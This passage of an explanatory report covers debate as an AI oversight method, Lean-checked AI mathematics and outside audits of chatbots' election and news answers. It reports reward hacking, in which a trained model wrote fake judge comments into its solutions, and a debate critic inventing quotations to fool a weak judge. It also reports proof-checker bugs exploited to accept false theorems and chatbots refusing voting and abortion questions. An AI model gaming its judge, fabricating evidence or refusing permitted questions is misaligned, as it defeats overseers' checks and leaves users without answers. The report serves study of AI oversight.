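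### 507 people judging Claude against Claude

Carro and colleagues also ran their own test of debate, without a hidden text. They recruited about 690 people online for five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, and kept 507 responses after exclusions. For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each copy defended its assigned statement for three rounds of up to 100 words each.

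One pair of statements concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government had supported research and then decided the flights weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist".

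Participants first said what they believed about the subject in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft existed. They then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again. In the consultancy group, each person instead questioned a single copy of Claude that defended one statement, which could be the false one.

| | Size | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
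| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the debate group started below chance. This is partly because the researchers wanted about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief, and randomly dropped responses from whichever side was too large. In the debate group, 47 people began with the true belief and 45 with the false one. Those with the true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Debate helped those with the false belief much more, raising their score from 20.0% to 44.4%, but this was still below chance.

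The final 57.6% is 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. People's changes of mind are better evidence for debate. After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did, without making them more accurate.

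The voting results also need care. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people in three of the experiments who had read the same debate, and the groups never met. Individuals in those experiments scored between 54% and 63% after the debate, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate. Three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time would reach a correct majority vote about 62% of the time, close to what the researchers found. In a separate experiment, groups discussed the question after the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

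Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether their verdicts were correct. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate, 75% were right. But only 28% of judges were that confident, so acting only on confident verdicts would leave most questions undecided.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves and had no experts verify them. At least one of their "true" general beliefs, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is open to dispute. The questions were also factual ones that someone could look up, although the researchers told participants not to.

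### AI models as judges

The same debates gave mixed results when AI models judged them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other large models changed little. Most of them already had the facts, so they had less to gain from the debates than people did, which makes the comparison in the paper's title slightly uneven.

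Before seeing any debate, the five large models were right 85–93% of the time. A person who asked Gemini 3 Flash would have done far better than one who read a debate and decided for themselves. Although asking a model directly is more accurate for someone with a question about Concorde today, the experiment is still useful because it covers the case where the user can't trust either system to be honest.

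Correlated errors also appeared in panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with the true general belief and others with the false one, then had them discuss the debate. In panels of three, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. When the panels mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, the pattern reversed: lone correct judges gave up their answer 18.7% of the time, and lone incorrect judges corrected theirs 25.8% of the time. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

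### Debate as a way of training models

In the original proposal, users would not normally see a debate. The company would use debates to train the model, which would then answer users directly. Until recently, there was little evidence that this worked.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't see the correct answers. Such training risks reward hacking, where the model learns to get high scores from the judge instead of solving the problem.

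Without debate, the model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. It began to insert comments into its solutions written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The judge read each solution and a short critique and voted eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

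| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain was only two points, but the model also stayed near its best for much longer. That matters more in practice, because a company without the correct answers can't tell when the model has started to get worse.

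In early trials with no word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Evidently, refuting a lie is not always easier than telling one when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach the players to fool the judge unless researchers restrict them.

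In the test described in the previous section, one critique gave most of the benefit of a longer exchange. Kenton and colleagues found the same with their ordinary judge. With their weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the ordinary judge reached with a single critique.

All of these problems had a known final answer, so the researchers could tell that debate was working. Companies would most want to use debate where no such answer exists, such as in judging a legal strategy or a summary of conflicting studies. In those cases, a judge may find a persuasive falsehood harder to recognise than a mistake in algebra.

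Mistakes by the judge may also do disproportionate harm. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied a mathematical model in which the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept. A system that learns from labelled answers can often keep the extra mistakes to about one per wrong label, but in some debate problems each wrong verdict can lead to many mistakes, however well the system learns. Nobody has measured how often this happens with real models.

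### Using debate without the training

Users can already get some benefit from debate by asking one AI system to argue for an answer and another, in a separate conversation, to argue against it. Carro's results suggest that this is safer than hearing only one side from a system that might be wrong or dishonest. It is most likely to help when the two systems disagree about something the user can look up, such as what is on a certain page of a report or whether Concorde ever carried passengers. The user should then look it up, because systems that have to defend a side may invent evidence for it.

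The user still has to trust that the opposing system knows enough to find the error. Two copies of the same model may share a false belief, and the opposing copy may then attack the wrong step. If the dispute never reaches a point that the user can check, the more persuasive system may win, so it is sensible to conclude that the debate hasn't settled the question.

Debate-trained models would require a different kind of trust. Users would see only an answer, and would have to rely on the company's choice of judge, its limits on the debaters, and gains in mathematics carrying over to the subject they asked about. An outside tester could check whether those gains carry over by taking legal or medical questions whose answers experts have already established and comparing how models trained with and without debate answer them.

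## Mathematical proofs checked by people and by computer

A debate helps a layperson only if it reaches a point they can check, and many arguments never do. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by breaking a proof into steps small enough for a computer program to check. Not every result needs this. AI systems settled three well-known mathematical problems in 2026, and people confirmed one by a short calculation, one by reading the proof and one by computer.

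### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps, which are rules that turn each point in space into another point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Mathematicians can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant from a map's formula. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two points that are very close together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that two distant points never do either.

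In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this was false, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had used the company's model Claude Fable to find a map that breaks the rule:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place:

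$$F(0,0,-\tfrac14)=F(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})=F(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})=(-\tfrac14,0,0)$$

For the last coordinate of the middle point, the sum is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Anyone who can handle fractions can check the other eight coordinates the same way. Checking the determinant requires some calculus or a moment with algebra software.

The map is a certificate, like the two factors of 1,022,117, and was much harder to find than to check. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's New, points out that a typical map of this size would have to satisfy about 1,300 equations at once to have a constant determinant. Tao thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find one. Nobody has to trust Fable or Anthropic to accept the result. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed it with separate proof-checking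 software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

### Nine mathematicians reading a proof

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, which happens when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, no arrangement does much better than a suitably spaced square grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

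The conjecture concerns how the number of pairs grows as more points are added, so no single arrangement could refute it. The disproof needed an argument that covers larger and larger sets of points, and someone had to follow that argument to check it. The Decoder reported at the time that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

A layperson must rely on those nine people, as Hardwig's layperson relies on experts. They are good witnesses because they could have found a mistake and had no obvious reason to hide one. But nine readers of the same text can all miss the same mistake in a plausible sentence, and experts can't give every AI proof this much attention. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Three were later retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics.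 None of the three came with a computer-checkable proof.

### How a proof assistant works

OpenAI's best-known result of the year is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that under a smooth outside force, the speed of the fluid in these equations can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. The model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into a language called Lean and verify it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat the check, so nobody has to rely on the company's claim.

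Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives an example that takes only two lines:

```lean
def large : Nat := 38
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := by decide
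```

The `def` line defines `large` as the whole number 38. The `theorem` line states that 37 is less than `large`, and `by decide` tells Lean to prove this by calculation.

A small program called the kernel makes the final check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already accepted or from a few basic rules. In this case, Lean defines "37 < 38" to mean "37 + 1 ≤ 38". That is the same as "38 ≤ 38", which holds because one rule is that every number is less than or equal to itself. If someone changed 38 to 36, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject the proof.

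The kernel checks a proof of millions of lines in the same way. An unreliable AI model can write the steps because the kernel checks every one, whereas the random checks described earlier leave some details unexamined.

Writing formal proofs used to take years. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he recalls that the formal version took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In September, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

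### What the reader still has to trust

People still have to trust three things: the kernel, the axioms and the match between the formal statement and the question they meant to ask.

Lean's kernel can have bugs, and two serious ones were found in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited the other. (The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1.) Lean's developers say they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

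The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, which works well against accidental bugs. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in another checker, nanoda. Someone trying to fool two checkers can therefore make both fail on the same proof, even if the checkers' accidental errors are independent.

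A stronger remedy is a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner built one, con-leche, in 2026 and describes how it came about in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Its guarantee relies on set theory, which most mathematicians accept as a foundation. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

**The axioms** are statements that Lean accepts without proof. An AI system could cheat by declaring the theorem an axiom and "proving" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so anyone who checks the list can easily catch this. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty.

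A theorem's statement is the hardest part for software to check. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right and compiles without errors, but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof that has no bearing on Fermat's question.

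A formal proof can also be sound but prove something other than the paper's main claim. Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume the code proves the main claim, just as a reader who finds that a cited page is on the right topic could assume it supports the claim citing it.

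In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) reports a different mismatch, between OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes theorem and the proof in its paper. This doesn't undermine the theorem, which needs only one correct proof, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct. A mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper should check it separately.

How much work it takes to check a statement has little to do with the length of the proof:

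| | Lean code | What people have to read to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | One line |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | A definition that experts have already vetted |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Formalising it was worthwhile partly because it exposed an issue in a published argument, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. But an AI-generated library supplied many of the definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most complicated ones. He considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions were right. This is reasonable because most mistakes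 in the definitions would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

Later proofs may reuse such definitions, so an unnoticed mistake could spread. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

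The Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, shows what a thorough check involves. Alpöge released an AI-generated proof on 20 November 2026, and volunteers verified it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had carefully vetted it.
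2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms, without anyone having to read its 17 million lines.

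### One outside force

The Navier–Stokes results show why a reader has to understand the statement even when software has checked every step. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the equations are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and ν its viscosity, or thickness. The last term, *f*, is an outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

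The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, lists four statements that would settle the problem. In two of them, C and D, a blow-up happens for some smooth start and some smooth force. OpenAI proved both. In its example, the fluid starts at rest and would never move without the force. The force stays finite and smooth throughout, and the fluid's own motion produces the blow-up.

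On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a proof that the fluid can blow up with no outside force. This is the stronger theorem because it also proves that a blow-up can happen for some smooth force *f*, since *f* can be zero. Proving a blow-up with a nonzero force would not show that one can happen without it. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem.

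AI systems also helped with related results on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity:

| | Who released it | Viscosity | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | No | Yes |
| September | OpenAI | No | No |
| September | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | No | No |
| November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Yes | No |

All five results have Lean proofs, and the headline "AI shows fluid equations can blow up" would fit every one of them. Someone who wants to know what happens to a fluid that nobody is stirring has to check whether the theorem includes *f*. They also have to know that none of these theorems shows that real water can reach infinite speed, because a blow-up means the equations have stopped describing the fluid correctly.

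### Whether a correct result is enough

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, connects the declaration to a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes work, which a Lean check can't settle either. Later that month, mathematicians told NPR that they weren't learning much from OpenAI's proof (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*).

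A proof can be correct long before anyone understands it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed the three November results by how well people understood them. The Euler proof was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof existed only as Lean code.

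Understanding can follow quickly, though. Within days of the Jacobian announcement, mathematicians had a geometric explanation of why the map sends three points to the same place. The map essentially multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different roots splits into such a pair in three ways, so three inputs give the same output. Tao's post explains this in detail, although he had no fully satisfying explanation for one step, which he called a miracle.

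In an October talk, Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a large clinical trial, if no human understood how the AI had found it. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, reports that critics thought Tao had missed the point, since a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously welcome the treatment. A reader of the Computational Complexity post argued similarly that software that solves integrals automatically gives no insight, but is exactly what people who just want the answer need.

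Hullman, a computer scientist, thinks the critics have misunderstood the worry, which is that the AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. If something then went wrong, nobody would know where to look. She therefore treats accountability as central, meaning that someone should be able to answer for a claim, describe what it rests on and respond to challenges. On her account, if a paper's authors can't explain its claims, readers have no one to consult when those claims fail.

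The critics have a strong case about theorems. An engineer who needs only the result can use it without understanding the proof, as long as the proven statement is the one the engineer needs. A medical treatment is different because a trial covers only certain patients for a certain time. Without an explanation of how the treatment works, doctors have less information to guide them when a patient has a second disease or a side effect appears years later. A patient with a few months to live might still sensibly take the treatment, but a healthy person offered a preventive drug should want to know more.

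Accountability also doesn't always require full understanding. The volunteers who verified the Riemann proof can say which statement they compared, which checkers they ran and which axioms the proof used, and anyone who doubts them can repeat the work. That meets much of Hullman's standard, even if none of them can explain why the hypothesis is true.

### Proofs about software

Programmers can also state what a program should do and prove that it always does so. The file-opening function that CriticGPT examined was supposed to refuse any file outside /safedir. Stated formally, the requirement is that for every path, if the function opens a file, that file is inside /safedir. The faulty function doesn't meet this requirement because it opens /safedir_private/salaries.txt. Anyone trying to prove the function correct would fail, even if they had never thought of that folder.

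But the proof would also need a mathematical description of how the computer stores files. If that description left out symbolic links, which also appeared in CriticGPT's critique, a repaired function could be proved correct and still open a file it should refuse.

The con-leche checker grew out of work with AI. In July 2026 Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory. That checker worked on a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. One part became a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which Breitner announced on a Lean forum's channel for AI-authored projects. The tool rebuilds complicated Lean definitions from simpler ones and writes proofs that the new versions obey the required rules. Lean can check those proofs, so a bug might make the tool fail but shouldn't cause Lean to accept a false rule. Users can therefore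 rely on the output without reading all of the AI-written code.

Proofs cover only what someone has specified. A tester who examined one program with a Lean proof found no errors in the proven code but found two bugs outside it. One could make the program stop responding, and nobody had written a specification that ruled it out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

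Most research done by AI has no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of checking such research, with formal proof at the top, then software tests and physical experiments, and human judgment and AI models' opinions near the bottom. Of the 24 AI research systems it examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% had the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

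### Why advice has no complete formal statement

Formal checks can cover parts of medical, legal and policy advice. A hospital could prove that its software never recommends two drugs with a known interaction or a dose above the maximum for a patient's weight. "The best treatment for this patient" is much harder to define. It depends on symptoms the patient may not have mentioned, on how they weigh a longer life against side effects, and on results that nobody will know for years.

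Many legal rules use words such as "reasonable", which courts interpret case by case. Suppose the office worker's contract clause is enforceable only if it gives the supplier reasonable notice. Someone could define reasonable as 30 days, and Lean could then prove that the clause complies. The supplier's lawyer would argue that 30 days was too short for this contract, and a judge would have to decide.

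With policy, people often disagree about the goal itself. A city council considering a rent cap could ask an AI system to prove that a proposal stays within budget under certain assumptions. But someone still has to weigh the interests of current tenants against those of people looking for a flat. If the council agreed on a formula for success, software could check the advice against it, but residents would then argue about the formula.

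## Outside tests of chatbots' election and news answers

Many questions people ask chatbots have a known answer, such as the deadline for registering to vote in Arizona, even though nobody can prove that a chatbot's advice is right in general. An outside organisation can look up the answers to hundreds of these questions, put the questions to several chatbots and publish how often each one is wrong. This gives users a track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence about an expert.

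### A test before the 2026 midterms

The US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products before the November 2026 elections. It announced the October results in Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the test would reflect what people search for. The questions covered voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

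For questions about voting logistics, they counted answers that stated a wrong or outdated fact. They also counted answers that could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated and 5.9% could mislead. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or say who judged the answers, though the nonprofit promised a full methodology with its final report.

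### Testing the product people use

The announcement also doesn't specify whether the researchers asked their questions on the chatbots' own websites or through an API, which lets programmers send questions to a model from their own software. The choice matters because a chatbot's website or app may add its own instructions, filters and notices. For example, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a trial Anthropic announced in 2024, in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up pointing users to the voting site TurboVote. A test that collects only the model's text would miss that pop-up.

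Still, a pop-up doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer beside it. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. That could be true even if a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong, and voters who trusted those answers might not have checked the sources.

A tester can measure how much the interface matters by asking questions through both interfaces and publishing both error rates, but this takes a large sample. With 100 random questions on each, the difference between error rates of 33% and 25% could easily be due to chance. The tester would need about 500 questions on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

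Results from a developer interface also matter to people who use a model through another company's app. In 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites, but noted that other AI services rely on them too.

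A second test in 2026 also found ChatGPT's model more accurate than Claude's. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a June study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on voters' questions about ten states. In English, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But the researchers used developer interfaces for both models, and they warn that voters might see different answers. If Claude's website adds safeguards that make its answers much more accurate, this test underrated Claude, and the October test made the same error if it also used a developer interface.

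### News answers in 18 countries

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free consumer versions of four assistants, which avoided the problem of developer interfaces. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked 30 questions, such as how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. They chose the questions from real searches and didn't try to trick the assistants. In total, 271 journalists scored 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

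The journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinions and the separation of opinion from fact. An accuracy problem counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. They found a significant problem on at least one of the five criteria in 45% of answers.

| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
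| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The last column uses the study's counts of answers and excludes misquotations, which the journalists scored separately. Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest serious factual errors. Its main fault was often giving no direct source, or one that didn't support the claim. That is a problem for someone who wants to check an answer, but a person who saw only the 76% figure might wrongly conclude that Gemini made factual errors more often than the others.

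Even this test didn't quite match ordinary use. Each question began with a request that the assistant use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test, so users at home might have got worse answers.

The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the BBC's part of this one. Easier questions may explain part of the improvement. The organisers had to choose them further in advance than before, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. EBU (2025) reported that the broadcasters wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but they don't appear to have published a 2026 round.

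### What a clean sample shows

Testers sometimes find no errors at all. The chance of this follows the same rule as the random schedule checks. For an error rate *p* and *n* random questions,

$$P(\text{no errors in the sample}) = (1-p)^n$$

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting 300 answers with no errors is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, which is what testers mean when they say they are 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so from 30 clean answers a tester can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 10%, and from 3,000 that it is probably below 0.1%.

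The US nonprofit States United found no factual errors in 402 answers about voting from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries (*AI and Elections*, 2026). A few months earlier, it had found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 402 answers puts the true error rate below about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

That would overstate what the test showed. During the study, Google began replacing its summaries with bare lists of links, which are very unlikely to contain a wrong deadline. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists. Excluding those 79 raises the limit to about 0.9%, and excluding the other lists would raise it further. The questions also covered only three states and weren't a random sample of what voters ask. States United counted incomplete answers separately from wrong ones, and ChatGPT left out at least one candidate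 in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

Users also can't infer from a low average error rate how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. In the broadcasters' study, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Answers about a law that changed last week are likely to have more errors than average.

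An error-free sample is even weaker evidence about rare kinds of question. Suppose one voting question in 200 concerns people with a past criminal conviction, and the chatbot gets all of those wrong and everything else right. It would still have about a 22% chance of a perfect score on a random sample of 300 questions, because the sample might include none of the ones it gets wrong. To catch such errors, testers can include more of the rare questions and report those results separately.

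They should do the same for questions where people rely most on the answer. Anthropic found that Claude's users were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. The nonprofit's 63 races were for Congress or governor, so its results may not apply to the contests where voters depended most on AI.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot stays the same. ChatGPT's default free model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 between the broadcasters' test in May and June 2025 and their report in October. A chatbot's behaviour can also change without an announcement. Metaxa and Engler's *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026) describes a system that asks AI models the same questions every week. It recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to discuss abortion while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication,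 and a return to the usual level a week later. Someone who tested only once could have missed the rise or mistaken it for normal behaviour.

### Why published error rates differ

Other tests found much higher error rates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test of four chatbots in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides.

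| Source for the test | When | What the rate measures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | Wrong facts in answers about voting | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Wrong or outdated answers in English | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated answers on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Bloomberg | Reported May 2026 | Election answers with at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
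| Wilkins | Reported November 2026 | Basic errors in voter guides | up to 48% |

These rates measure different things. A voter guide makes many claims, so it has more chances to contain an error than an answer about one deadline. The rates also depend on what counts as a bad answer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure rises from 12% to 29% if it includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a required step. Its researchers also chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which made the test harder than average.

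Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a chatbot that refuses every hard question can have a very low error rate and still be little use to a voter. A fair rating needs to show refusal rates alongside error rates. In the test for Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

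Small differences between chatbots may be due to chance. Each model in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test answered 150 ordinary voting questions in English, which leaves a margin of error of about five or six percentage points either way. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 89% to 84%, is too small to rank them with confidence. GPT-5.5's 25-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large to be due to chance, though the developer interface may have affected it.

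### What makes a tester trustworthy

A user who relies on a rating is trusting the tester instead of the chatbot, so others need to be able to check the tester's work. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue published all of its questions and offers its full data to other researchers. Its staff wrote the correct answers from official sources before scoring the responses. An AI model then flagged possible errors, and seven analysts made the final judgments and rechecked a sample of 300. An AI model also scored the answers to a separate set of questions that contained false or misleading claims, and people checked only 5% of those scores.

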